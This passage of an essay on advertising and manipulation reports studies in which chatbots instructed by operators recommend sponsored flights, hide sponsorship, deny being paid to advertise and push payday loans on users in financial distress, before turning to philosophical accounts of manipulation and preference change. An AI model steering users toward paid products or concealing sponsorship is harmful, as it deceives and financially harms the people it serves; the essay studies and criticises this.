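log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = *a* − *b* × (extra cost ÷ customer's wealth) + *g* × commission

The log-odds rise with the probability of a recommendation. *a* reflects the model's underlying tendency to recommend the sponsor, *b* the weight it gives to the customer's loss and *g* the weight it gives to the company's gain. The two weights are on a comparable scale. When it reasoned before answering, Gemini 3 Pro had a *b* of 2.57 and a *g* of 0.01, so the customer's finances affected its choice and the commission hardly did. For GPT-5.1, the figures were 0.81 and 0.35. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsor almost every time, regardless of the customer's loss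 or the company's gain. Most models took some account of what the customer could afford, but when customers had money only for the cheaper flight, the models still recommended the expensive one 21% of the time on average.

Another of the team's tests comes closer to a stated goal. This time the customer named an airline and asked to book with it, and the researchers recorded whether the model brought up a sponsored flight anyway. These are the results for four of the models. Each range covers both types of customer, with and without reasoning where the researchers tested both:

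| Model | Brought up the sponsored flight | Described it more favourably | Left out that it was sponsored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 93–97% | 35–38% |
| GPT-5.1 | 81–94% | 18–51% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66–93% | 3–34% | 65–74% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 56–90% | 0–4% | 95–100% |

The last two columns count only the responses that mentioned the sponsored flight. Mentioning an alternative can help the customer, and the researchers found no false statements about either flight. These four models also rarely hid the price. But a customer who doesn't know that an airline paid for the suggestion can't judge how much to trust it. Claude 4.5 Opus hardly ever talked up the sponsor's flight, but it almost never revealed the sponsorship.

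The most troubling test involved payday loans, which are very expensive short-term loans. Wu and colleagues told ten models to promote two payday lenders when the models believed it was "necessary for the user's benefit". Users then described a money problem and asked what to do. One was a few hundred dollars short on the rent, another couldn't afford insulin for a younger brother, and another had just gambled away their life savings. Nine of the ten models recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus did so in no more than 1% of trials. A model can therefore decline such a request, and the instruction gave all ten a reason to, because it asked them to consider whether a loan would help.

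OpenAI's rules bar ads from conversations about gambling or severe financial hardship, so they should keep ads out of a conversation like the gambler's. GPT-5.1's results therefore don't describe what ChatGPT's users see. But they show that the separation between ads and answers depends on the company choosing to maintain it. A company could end that separation by adding a sentence or two of hidden instructions to an existing model.

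Companies have since released newer models, and results varied too much between models to assume that the new ones behave the same way. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight test on ten open models and two from OpenAI. For the open models, it found a similar underlying tendency to recommend the sponsor, at 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.86 in the original study. It also found that users could greatly reduce the effect by wording their requests differently.

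### What people think when they find the ads

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that worked ads into its answers and tested it with 179 Americans, who weren't told at first that the study was about advertising. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5. It used each person's messages to identify a topic and build a profile of their interests and personality, then picked a product related to the topic and mentioned it in the reply. Some participants saw a "Sponsored" link under these replies, some saw the ads without a label, and a third group used a chatbot without ads.

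The tasks included drawing up a meal plan and writing a cover letter. In one cover letter, the chatbot wrote that the applicant, a teacher, used the design tool Canva to make classroom materials. The applicant would have delivered this ad to a possible employer, which makes it stranger than a poster in a waiting room.

About half of the people shown the label said they hadn't noticed it. Many participants noticed brand names but took them for ordinary suggestions. Some thought the advertisers' links were references, which made the answers seem better supported. People rated the GPT-4o chatbot with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than the one without ads. Each group had only about 30 people, so the exact ratings matter less than the fact that the ads didn't put people off.

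Opinions changed once participants knew about the advertising. Many called it manipulative or intrusive, and some felt tricked. One participant compared a chatbot to a library or a school, and thought ads made it less like one. Another complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. Participants had first answered a series of questions about advertising and manipulation, which may have encouraged criticism. The chatbot also inserted an ad wherever one was remotely relevant, probably more often than a company would risk.

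Knowing about an ad also changes where people want it. In *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), readers compared versions of the same answer with the same ad placed before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. They tended to prefer an unlabelled ad late in the answer and a labelled ad after the answer, where they also said they would be most likely to click on it. So a company that labels its ads may lose nothing by keeping them out of the answer, at least if the ad itself stays the same. Salvi and colleagues' results suggest that it could still earn much more by having the chatbot promote the products itself.

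Tang and colleagues also found that only four participants clicked on the "Sponsored" link, while about 18 asked the chatbot about the advertising or told it to stop. They report that GPT-4o tended to prioritise these requests over the ads, while GPT-3.5 struggled to leave the ads out.

Ruth might do the same and tell ChatGPT that she doesn't want to see pastries. OpenAI lets users dismiss an ad, delete their advertising data and stop the system from using past chats to choose ads. The last option would stop the system from using her late-night cravings to choose ads, but also from taking her diet into account.

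## Why should a stated goal count for more than a purchase?

If Ruth tells a chatbot that she is giving up sugar, then orders croissants from an ad beside its answer, the company has two conflicting signs of what she wants. Economic models of temptation don't establish which should count for more, though an economist might trust the order because she paid for it, whereas stating her goal was free.

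### What a resolution has in its favour

Ruth had time to think about her goal. On Thursday afternoon she could weigh her blood sugar against her pleasure in pastry and remember how she had felt on previous Fridays. At ten at night she was looking at an ad with a picture and a button. Time doesn't guarantee a good decision, but it lets her consider more of what she cares about.

People also go to some trouble to hold themselves to their goals, as Allcott and colleagues' participants did when they set limits on their phones. In *Nudge* (2008), a book about steering people's choices without restricting them, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein write that many smokers, drinkers and overeaters will pay somebody to help them choose better. They also describe a dinner party where guests thanked Thaler for taking away a bowl of cashews they were rapidly emptying.

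Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, accepts that those guests wanted the help. But he thinks that people who pay for help are a small minority of those whose diets worry Thaler and Sunstein. This is a good objection to steering a whole population towards salad. It has less force in Ruth's case, because she has said what she wants.

People who pay for help with a goal also answer the objection that stating a goal requires no sacrifice. Suppose Ruth spends $5 on an app that blocks food deliveries, then turns it off and spends $9 on croissants. Her two purchases conflict, so anyone who judges what she wants by what she buys still has to decide which purchase to go by.

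### Two addicts and a dieter

Another argument for stated goals is that people identify with them. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) gives an influential account of what this means. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as eat a croissant, and a second-order desire is a desire about one's desires, such as wanting not to want the croissant. Frankfurt was most interested in second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to move them to act. A person can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition, like Frankfurt's imagined doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving in order to understand his patients but doesn't want to take the drug.

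Frankfurt then compared two addicts, neither of whom can stop. The unwilling addict hates his craving and wants his desire to abstain to prevail. When he takes the drug, he can meaningfully say that the force moving him is not his own. The willing addict is delighted with his craving. If it faded, he would do whatever was necessary to get it back, as the university course page *Frankfurt's Theory* explains. Frankfurt held that this man takes the drug of his own free will, even though he would take it whatever he wanted. (Frankfurt also described a "wanton" addict, who doesn't care which of his desires wins.)

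Suppose Ruth and her neighbour both order croissants at ten on Thursday night. Ruth wishes she had resisted her craving. Her neighbour likes being a man who eats pastry at night, and would be sorry to lose the taste for it. The delivery firm records two identical orders. On Frankfurt's account, only the neighbour acted on a desire he identifies with. Ruth's stated goal is the best evidence the firm could have of this difference.

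Ruth usually scrolls past the ad, so the comparison shows only how her order can misrepresent her, not that she was powerless to refuse.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is still only a desire, so it is unclear why it should have special authority. Ruth might also wish she worried less about sugar, and that third-order desire would favour the croissants. Frankfurt describes what inner conflict is like, but he doesn't show that the desire a person identifies with is the wiser one.

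### When the goal is the problem

Ruth may not identify with her declared goal. Engelen and Ivanković say in *What I Really, Really Want* that someone who wants a healthier life but never goes for a run is failing to satisfy their "true preferences", provided they are really committed to the aim. Ruth may have announced her diet because both of her friends were on one.

Other people affect how hard someone tries to keep a goal. *Taking the New Year's Resolution Test seriously* (Grubiak, Isoni and colleagues, 2021) describes a study by Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues in which 205 people reported their desires several times a day for a week. When a desire clashed strongly with a goal, people were more likely to resist it if somebody else was there. The study doesn't establish whether company helps people do what they really want or makes them put on a show.

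People also change their minds without telling anyone. A goal that Ruth set in January may still be in her food-tracking app in August, after she has dropped it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how AI systems affect people's preferences, warns that serving what someone wants at one moment can misrepresent their longer-term commitments. An old purchase can mislead too, but new purchases are added to Ruth's order history automatically, whereas she has to remember to change her goal.

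A harder case is a goal that is sincere, current and dangerous. Suppose Maya has anorexia and tells a chatbot that she wants to lose weight. She has thought about it for months, has paid for a calorie-counting app, and regards her hunger as a weakness that isn't really part of her. Every argument for respecting Ruth's goal applies to Maya's. But a system that helps Maya lose weight harms her, and giving in to an ad for pizza may be good for her. The interviews with people who saw weight-loss ads after an eating disorder suggest that a company might serve Maya's goal by selling her another diet.

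Maya's purchases would be no better a guide, because she buys diet products. She may also tell a friend on Sunday that she wants to recover, then eat almost nothing on Monday. Her case shows that a stated goal can't be the final authority on what is good for someone, but it doesn't support giving purchases that authority.

### Emily leaves her chemistry degree

Nomy Arpaly goes further, arguing that acting against one's own judgement can be the more rational course. In *On Acting Rationally against One's Best Judgment* (2000), she imagines Emily, who has always believed that she should get a doctorate in chemistry. In the programme, Emily is restless and sad. The work doesn't suit her talents, and the students who are happy there are very unlike her. She notices these things but leaves them out when she considers whether to stay, and always concludes that she should. One day she quits on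 impulse, calling herself lazy. According to Arpaly, Emily has responded to good reasons that she missed when deliberating. The blog post *acting rationally* (2019) stresses that quitting is rational for Emily even though she didn't decide to do it by deliberating.

*Rational Akrasia* (2009), a philosopher's blog post defending Arpaly, gives a more extreme example. During a bout of depression, a new mother judges that her baby will ruin her life and that she ought to abandon it. She can't bring herself to do it, because she loves the child. Her friends would say her common sense had won.

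A reader of the post objected that a person's judgement is her best guess about what to do, so ignoring it can't be rational. The blogger replied that the mother has misread what her own beliefs and desires (including her love for the baby) support, so her judgement isn't a reasonable guess that turned out badly.

Ruth's lapse could be like Emily's. Perhaps the diet has made her bad-tempered and she has started avoiding dinners with friends, but she never counts this when she reviews her goal. If that is why she placed Thursday's order, the order may be wiser than the resolution. But Arpaly's argument doesn't apply to every lapse. Emily's impulse responded to real problems with her degree, while seeing an attractive photograph when she is tired gives Ruth no new reason to eat sugar.

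Arpaly also distinguishes an account of rationality from an instruction manual. It may be true that Emily should go against her best judgement, but an instruction to do so whenever her judgement is wrong would be useless to her, because she can't tell when it is wrong. An advertising system needs something like a manual. It can't identify the nights when Ruth would do better to follow her craving than her plan, and its operator has a financial interest in concluding that there are many.

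### Jane chooses the cream cake

Sugden doubts that goals deserve priority for a different reason. He imagines Jane, an overweight cafeteria customer who knows what dieticians advise and usually chooses cream cake over fruit. She might say that she always resolves not to have the cake and can't resist it. But she might also say that she doesn't care about living to a great age, that she will eat better in a few years, or that her grandparents were fat and lived long lives. These may be poor reasons, but giving them isn't admitting to a failure of self-control. Even if Jane breaks a resolution, she might say that she doesn't believe in being obsessive about resolutions. She would then be choosing spontaneity, which Sugden thinks a person can coherently value.

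Christian Schubert's *Opportunity and Preference Learning* (2015) criticises the theory behind this view. Sugden replies, in a paper with the same title, that he values each person's opportunity to satisfy whatever preferences they want to act on at the time. A person can regard her future preferences as her own, even if they are not the ones she would now like to have. Ruth is then as much herself when she orders at ten o'clock as she was when she made the plan. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden also rejects the need for anything like Frankfurt's second-order endorsement, and treats autonomy as a person's own sense of being in control of what she does.

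With Grubiak and colleagues, Sugden tested how people judge these conflicts. They asked 240 British adults how well they recognised themselves in 32 statements, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely well). These are the average ratings for five of them, converted where necessary so that a higher number always means stronger agreement:

| Statement, paraphrased | Average rating |
|---|---|
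| Occasional treats make me happy, even if they are bad for me | 5.9 |
| I wish I took more exercise | 5.2 |
| It is important to be able to resist temptation | 4.8 |
| After a healthy dish, I often wish I had chosen something tastier | 3.8 |
| After ordering dessert in a restaurant, I often feel regret | 2.7 |

Respondents identified more with regretting the healthy dish than with regretting the dessert. Overall, they favoured spontaneity about as often as self-control. The sample wasn't representative, and the researchers didn't select people who were trying to change their diets, so Ruth might answer quite differently. Still, the survey is a reason not to assume that everyone who eats a dessert wishes someone had stopped them.

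Grubiak and colleagues also cite a diary study of 142 people by Liam Delaney and Leonhard Lades. On an average day, a participant had about ten desires that conflicted with a goal, tried to resist five or six of them, and failed about twice. So people often act against a goal without trying to resist, which supports Sugden. But two failures a day is a lot for a problem he considers exceptional. Sugden has since called his scepticism about self-control problems "perhaps too casual".

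Schubert objects that a person who rejects all self-constraint is hardly a convincing role model. Sugden concedes that some people would choose to have others restrain them, for example from taking harmful and addictive products. He also recognises that markets serve such people badly, because firms sell both the constraint and the means to escape it. Ruth can buy an app that blocks food deliveries, then see an ad offering a discount as soon as she switches it off.

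Sugden's argument is strongest against taking croissants away from Ruth. If a platform only stops showing her the ad, she can still order them whenever she likes. Ads do tell people about opportunities they might otherwise miss, but Ruth has known about this one for months.

### Three standards for settling the conflict

Thaler and Sunstein's standard is what Ruth would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control, or in short, if she were informed and calm. This works well when someone has missed a fact. Ruth has all the facts, so the standard has to rely on her being calm, and that is hard to justify. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. Deferring to Ruth's calm preference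 already assumes that it should count for more than her emotional one.

Sugden adds that nobody has explained how to identify the errors this standard is supposed to remove. If customers choose whichever food comes first on the counter, and would still do so with full attention and information, removing their errors won't reveal what they really want. Many behavioural economists reply, in his paraphrase, that people's mistakes are too obvious to need a definition. That may be true of some mistakes, but without a definition a company is free to decide which ones are obvious. The standard may also fail Maya, who can be calm and well informed about nutrition while planning to starve herself.

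Another option is to go by what people say afterwards, as when Thaler's guests thanked him. This avoids guessing what an idealised version of a person would say. But the answer comes too late to decide whether to show the ad, and it depends on when the person is asked. Ruth may regret the croissants on Friday, have forgotten them by Sunday, and remember them fondly in ten years. Maya might look back on the pizza with horror, at least until she recovers. Ruth may also talk herself into approving of what she did because that is more comfortable than admitting a mistake.

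Under an objective standard, what counts is what is actually good for people, whatever they think. This gives the right answer about Maya, and may be the only one of the three standards that reliably does. Its weakness is that someone has to decide what is good for everybody else. Jane doesn't want a very long life, and a doctor can't prove her wrong about that. The standard can also leave out goals that have nothing to do with welfare. If a man is fasting for religious reasons, a burger ad at noon works against something he cares about deeply, even if the burger wouldn't harm his body.

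When these standards conflict, we can compare the harm each mistake would do. If a platform hides the croissant ad and Ruth has secretly given up her diet, she loses very little, because she can still open the delivery app. If it shows her the ad and she meant what she said, she may spend the evening struggling with temptation or break her resolution. That is a good reason to give her stated goal more weight than her past orders. The same comparison is also a reason not to sell things in the name of a goal, since showing Maya a diet plan could do her a great deal of harm, while hiding a pizza ad from her probably does little.

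### If the ad changes the goal

All of this becomes harder if ads can change goals as well as purchases. Suppose 100 dieters order croissants after seeing an ad, and on Friday only 30 are glad they did. The delivery firm promises to raise that share to 60%. It could stop showing the ad to 50 of the people who regret ordering, leaving 50 orders and 30 satisfied customers. Or it could run ads presenting pastry as self-care until 30 of the regretful dieters drop their goal, leaving 100 orders and 60 satisfied customers. Both methods reach 60%, but the second brings in twice as many orders. (The figures are invented.)

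The circularity problem is that the firm justifies an ad by citing people's later approval, which the ad helped to produce. *Constructive Alignment* makes the general point that a system's success at satisfying people's expressed preferences doesn't show whether it respects their agency or shapes what they come to want.

Philosophers disagree about whether the origin of an endorsement matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* contrasts theories of freedom based only on a person's present psychology with theories that also include its history. On the first view, it makes no difference that an ad campaign led Ruth to wholeheartedly enjoy her croissants, but on the second it might. History can also count against her original goal. If diet ads gave Ruth the idea that sugar was shameful, her resolution is partly a product of advertising.

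One possible solution is to compare what people want now with what they would have wanted without the system's influence. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, review two versions of this idea. In one, a system serves people according to the preferences they would have had without ever using it. In the other, designers penalise the system for causing "unnatural" changes, and count a change as natural if randomly chosen recommendations would also have produced it. Ashton and Franklin object that people welcome some of the changes these methods would prevent. A forum post, *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, adds that even a plain fact can change what someone wants. It considers having a system aim for the conclusions a person would reach with unlimited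 time to reflect, but its author has no idea how to train a system to do this.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that looking for what a person would prefer if better informed is only a partial solution, because it leaves open how to help someone whose values really do change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of what a system should aim for when it can influence people's preferences. Each one either allows influence that people wouldn't want or makes the system too cautious to be very useful.

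### Asking people how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin propose that systems learn people's meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences, which are close to Frankfurt's second-order desires. Someone who enjoys a film but wishes they didn't has a guilty pleasure. People can also want their tastes to change. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, and might be grateful for a series of recipes that brought about that change.

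People also have preferences about how their preferences change, which Franklin and colleagues call "preference-change preferences". Ruth might be happy for a nutritionist to talk her out of the diet, but not for a bakery to wear her down until she drops it. That preference gives her grounds to object to the self-care ads even if she ends up contented.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system could predict how a recommendation would change someone and ask permission first, much as film ratings warn viewers what to expect. It could also show people what it has inferred about them. If it told Ruth that she seemed to like pastries late at night, she could answer that she didn't want to encourage that taste.

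A film board only has to describe what is in a film, whereas this system would have to predict how an ad will affect a particular viewer. Advertisers struggle to measure whether their ads change what people buy, let alone what people want to want. Such a change may also come from hundreds of ads that each have a tiny effect, and nobody will answer a question about each one.

The answers would also need careful handling because, as Franklin and colleagues note, people may misreport their preferences and the wording of a question can change the reply. They also warn that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong desire. Ruth may vaguely wish she were indifferent to sugar and still passionately love her grandmother's honey cake. Maya may want to want food even less than she does now, so her stated meta-preferences could simply reflect her illness too.

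The circularity can also return with meta-preferences because, as Ashton and Franklin admit, a system might change these first and then obtain people's genuine consent to everything else. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but say nobody knows how easily a system could shift them.

In Grubiak and colleagues' survey, a brief reminder of pleasure hardly moved people's considered views. Before answering, half of the participants recalled a meal they had loved, and the other half recalled an effort they had made for their health. Their average scores on the scale from spontaneity to self-control were almost identical, at 4.06 and 4.08. Sugden has suggested that momentary cues may shift people's sense of what matters as much as they shift purchases, and this result is some evidence against that. But the participants had no dessert in front of them, and a survey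 that took most of them less than ten minutes can't show what months of advertising would do.

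## When does such an ad manipulate rather than persuade?

Ruth's ten o'clock croissant ad gives her no new reason to order, so it isn't rational persuasion. It isn't coercion either, because she can put the phone down. But it isn't necessarily manipulation, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people influence each other in many other ways that seem harmless. Someone who dresses up for an interview gives the employer hardly any evidence of what they are usually like, and a graphic picture of the damage smoking does may tell smokers nothing new. A good definition of manipulation would exclude these but still cover lies, guilt trips and nagging. Philosophers have proposed several definitions, and they give different answers about whether Ruth's ad is manipulative.

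### Hidden influence

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator changes what a person believes, wants or does without her noticing, usually by exploiting a weakness in how she makes decisions. The person acts without fully understanding why, and feels like a puppet if she finds out.

Their clearest case is the disputed 2017 report about Facebook and unhappy teenagers. They argue that timing ads for the moments when teenagers felt worst would be manipulation "beyond any doubt", because few of the teenagers would know why they were seeing that ad just then.

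Susser and colleagues distinguish manipulation from open temptation. Suppose you love martinis but shouldn't drink, and your friends parade the finest martinis in front of you so that they won't be the only ones drinking. You can see what they are doing, so you can take it into account and try to resist. If you struggle and give in, you still made the choice. Now suppose other friends share articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing that you will see them, and you decide to stay sober without realising that they planned this. Susser and colleagues count the articles as manipulation and the martinis as mere temptation, even though the articles led you to do what you thought you should.

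On this account, Ruth's ad manipulates her at most through its timing. The croissant is in plain view above the word "Sponsored", like the martini, but Ruth may not realise that the ad appears at ten because she has given in at ten before. If the label included this reason, nothing important would be hidden and the ad would only tempt her. Susser and colleagues also require somebody to intend the influence to be hidden, which is hard to show when a company publishes a general description of how it picks ads.

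The standard objection is that many manipulators work in the open. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides neither the method nor the aim, and the target of a guilt trip often knows what is happening. Gorin gives the example of an employee who openly tries to get a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to relapse so that he can beat her to a promotion. Susser and colleagues reply that he has coerced her if she can't resist, and persuaded her with bad reasons if she can but doesn't.

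Neither description fits her very well. He hasn't threatened her, and she has an acceptable alternative, to stay sober. If she drinks while still convinced that she shouldn't, no reason has changed her mind. Ruth's complaint is similar, since she knew what she was doing and wishes she hadn't done it.

Some philosophers say instead that the manipulator's intention must be hidden, or at least deniable. This doesn't help with the teenager, whose intention is obvious. It also implies that the bakery isn't manipulating anyone, because everyone knows it wants to sell croissants.

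### Interfering with a person's reasons

Hardly anything bypasses reason altogether in the way people imagine subliminal advertising does, though this is another common idea of how manipulation works. A guilt trip, for example, needs its target to think about what she has done.

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that a person can manipulate you without making you reason badly. Suppose someone plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months. Until then, he gives you only sensible advice and sound arguments so that you will trust him. You reason well, but he is still manipulating you. A shopping app could do something similar by recommending real bargains until its users stopped checking prices.

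Gorin later proposed that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Massimo Renzo has a related account, in which the manipulator uses a person's own ability to think to intentionally interfere with her efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she doesn't do what she has reason to do, or does it for the wrong reason.

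One of Gorin's examples fits this approach. A doctor doesn't want to give an expensive treatment to a 90-year-old patient who insists on having it. He tells her, truthfully, that 10% of patients don't survive the treatment, rather than that 90% do. She thinks it over and refuses the treatment. The doctor chose that wording because it would lead her away from what her own values supported.

Another of his examples is closer to Ruth's case. Two people are walking to the theatre. One wants to miss the play, and so sets off the other's compulsive need to check the stove. She turns back, although she had decided to go and has learned nothing new. The croissant ad likewise sets off a craving that pulls Ruth away from a decision she has made. But her craving is weaker than a compulsion, and on most nights she scrolls past the ad.

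It is also unclear which reasons count. If Ruth's reasons are the ones she accepts on reflection, the ad interferes with them. If they depend on what is good for her, and she has a history of eating too little, the ad may help her do what she has most reason to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several other kinds of reason and says these accounts are hard to assess until their defenders specify which kind they mean.

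### Trickery

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Her beliefs should be true and relevant, her emotions should suit the situation, and she should most want to do what she thinks she has most reason to do. For Noggle, manipulation is an attempt to move a lever away from its ideal setting.

Shakespeare's Iago is the best example of manipulation. He uses hints and a misplaced handkerchief to convince Othello that his wife is unfaithful, then encourages his jealousy until Othello kills her. The account of manipulation also covers an advertiser who suggests, without lying outright, that a certain car will make its owner young and sexy.

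Noggle counts temptation as manipulation too. His example is Satan reminding Christ, who is fasting in the wilderness, that he is hungry and could turn the stones into bread. Satan manipulates Christ by trying to make him want bread more than he wants to do what he thinks best, even though Satan says nothing false and hides nothing. Ruth's ad seems to be temptation of this kind.

Noggle, however, judges manipulation by the settings that the influencer thinks are ideal for the other person, for the same reason that someone who sincerely says something false isn't lying. So a baker manipulates Ruth by sending her the photograph while thinking she ought to stick to her diet, but not by sending it in the sincere belief that she would be better off eating croissants. Noggle accepts that a sincere advertiser doesn't manipulate, "if any such there be". In practice, the bakery has probably never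 heard of Ruth, so it has no view about what she should want.

Anne Barnhill accepts most of this account but adds that the manipulator makes a person fall short of the ideal in a way that is typically against that person's self-interest, or probably is in this case. This fits the common feeling that manipulators take advantage of people. It also means the croissant ad could manipulate Ruth if she has high blood sugar, but perhaps not if her diet is the start of a relapse into eating too little.

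But manipulation can benefit its target. Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend makes her feel guilty to stop her. The guilt trip is in her interest, but it still looks like manipulation. Barnhill's definition may cover it, since guilt trips typically don't serve the people who receive them. If so, it could also cover an ad that happens to benefit Ruth, provided ads of that kind usually harm people.

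The trickery account has more difficulty explaining manipulation by pressure. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk imagines Mark, a terrible cook who tells his wife, Carola, that he will hurt himself if she doesn't eat his food. Mark isn't trying to give her a false belief, and any alarm she feels is appropriate, so it is hard to say which of her levers he has moved away from its ideal setting.

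### Pressure and weak spots

Faden, Beauchamp and King gave an early account of manipulation as pressure in their 1986 book on informed consent. In their example, a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if his patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced that she needs it, but she takes it to stay on good terms with him. She could refuse, though it would be awkward. They place such cases between rational persuasion, which involves no pressure, and coercion, which is very hard to resist.

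Most philosophers who write about pressure treat it as only one kind of manipulation, because a manipulator can also use trickery. Iago, for example, tricks Othello without pressing him to do anything.

A single croissant ad puts very little pressure on Ruth, because nobody gets upset with her if she ignores it, though repeated ads are more like nagging. If Gul and Pesendorfer are right that resisting temptation is itself unpleasant, even a single ad makes refusing unpleasant, but the unpleasantness comes from her own appetite, not from any threat by the bakery.

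In 1978 Joel Rudinow proposed that manipulation works by deception or by "playing upon a supposed weakness" of the other person, a definition that covers both Iago and the doctor. Rudinow counts pressure as manipulation only if the person applying it targets a weakness that they expect to stop the other person from resisting.

Ruth's habit of giving in at ten o'clock is such a weakness. A marketer who chose that hour because dieters are tired by then would be manipulating them, but a bakery that set only a delivery area and a budget would not, because it made no assumptions about the people who see its ad.

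The definition is useful for sorting cases, but it doesn't explain what lying to someone and playing on her weakness have in common. It may also be too broad. A host who brings out a particularly good cheese for a guest he knows can't resist it is playing on a weakness, but most guests would be delighted.

### Getting someone to make a mistake

In a later paper, *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, Noggle (2020) offers an explanation of what trickery and pressure have in common. He claims that manipulative pressure works only if its target acts akratically, that is, against her own judgement.

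The example of the nagging teenager shows how this might work. Suppose a mother thinks her son shouldn't have a new phone. He asks forty times without changing her mind. The next time he asks, her will gives way and she buys the phone, still thinking she shouldn't. Now suppose she instead decides that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone. She then acts on her own judgement, buying the phone to end the nagging. On Noggle's account, she gives in to manipulative pressure only in the first case.

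Noggle connects pressure with trickery by arguing that believing a lie is a mistake in thinking and acting against one's own judgement is a mistake in action. Noggle concludes that manipulation is an attempt to get someone to make a mistake. *Manipulation* (Noggle, 2025) develops the theory at book length and covers everyday tactics such as flattery, gaslighting and emotional blackmail. *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026), a paper in the Journal of Practical Ethics' *Forthcoming Articles & Letters*, discusses the theory's four main elements.

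This account fits Ruth's complaint better than the others. She can say the ad manipulated her without finding a lie in it or showing that the bakery pressured her in the ordinary sense. The account also explains why open tactics can be manipulative. A mother can know her son is nagging her and still give in, and Ruth can recognise that the ad is meant to tempt her and still order.

The weak point is the claim that pressure requires weakness of will. Carola may reasonably judge that eating a bad lunch is better than letting Mark hurt himself. She then acts on that judgement and seems to make no mistake. Noggle could reply that Mark has coerced her, because his threat leaves her no acceptable alternative.

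That reply is less convincing for sulking. In an example from *Manipulative Actions*, Hansel sulks because he wants Chinese food, although it is Gretel's turn to choose and she wants Lebanese. Noggle supposed that Hansel wanted her to give his wishes more weight than they deserved. But Gretel may think his wishes deserve no weight, and give in because she prefers Chinese food to an evening with a sulking man. That looks like a sensible decision. If Hansel has still manipulated her, manipulative pressure can work without weakness of will.

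Shlomo Cohen, who published a rival book in 2025, has also criticised the theory. In *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, De Marco and Davies announced two special issues on the dispute. In the first, scheduled for September 2026, Noggle and Cohen will each set out a view and respond to the other's. In the second, planned for March 2027, four more philosophers will comment.

### Can an honest, labelled ad manipulate?

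Suppose the croissant ad has a clear label, gives the price and sugar content, and adds, "You are seeing this because you often order at this time." Susser and colleagues could not object that it hides anything. On Noggle's account, the ad could still manipulate Ruth, because she can know all this and act against her judgement anyway. Even an honest ad can depend on that failure of will if it is well timed.

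For this to happen, Ruth must still think at ten o'clock that she shouldn't order, and by then she may no longer think so. The philosopher Schwenkler describes temptation that works by changing a person's mind. A devil who wants a writer to watch football instead of working on a paper might point out how far away the deadline is and how easily he could make up the time. The devil exploits the writer's ability to reconsider his plans, which is a rational ability because people often have good reason to reconsider.

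An ad with the words "You've earned it" works much the same way. If Ruth agrees and orders, she is acting on her new judgement, so her will hasn't failed. Noggle could still find a mistake if the ad changed her mind with a bad reason, but this would be trickery rather than pressure. If she changes her mind because the ad truthfully tells her that the bakery now sells a sugar-free croissant, she has a good reason, and the ad has persuaded her.

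When Ruth rules out the cake on Wednesday and eats it on Thursday, she may have come to think she should eat it, or she may eat it while thinking she shouldn't. The economists' model of present bias can't distinguish these cases, because her order and her regret on Friday look the same in both. To find out which happened, somebody would have to ask her at ten o'clock what she thought she ought to do.

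To manipulate Ruth, the advertiser must also be trying to get her to make the mistake. The bakery wants to sell croissants, whether or not Ruth thinks she should buy one. If it advertises to everyone within two miles, most of its customers make no mistake, and her lapse is a side effect. But if a firm picked out people who had recently given up sugar and advertised to them at the hour when they usually gave in, it would be relying on them to act against their judgement. The moment-based targeting that FARE describes falls in between, because people can buy on impulse without thinking that they shouldn't.

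Susser and colleagues count an offer of overtime pay as persuasion, because it openly gives employees a reason to work late. An advertiser might object that the ad also merely makes an offer, since twenty-minute delivery is a reason to order. But that reason isn't new to Ruth, so the ad adds only a reminder and a picture, at a time when she finds them hard to resist.

Letting outsiders decide what counts as a mistake is also dangerous. Sarah Skwire made this criticism of the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, who describe many marketing practices as manipulative. She suggested they did so because they couldn't believe anyone would freely choose what customers chose. The mistake account avoids some of this danger if we judge Ruth's purchase by her own standards.

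But the account must then judge Maya by her own view of what she should do. If a pizza ad gets Maya, who has anorexia, to eat when she thinks she shouldn't, the ad may manipulate her even though the meal does her good. Noggle can accept this, because an act can be manipulative without harming anyone. It would be harder to convince Arpaly that Maya has made a mistake, since Arpaly thinks acting against one's judgement is sometimes more rational than following it.

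### Does temptation wear people down?

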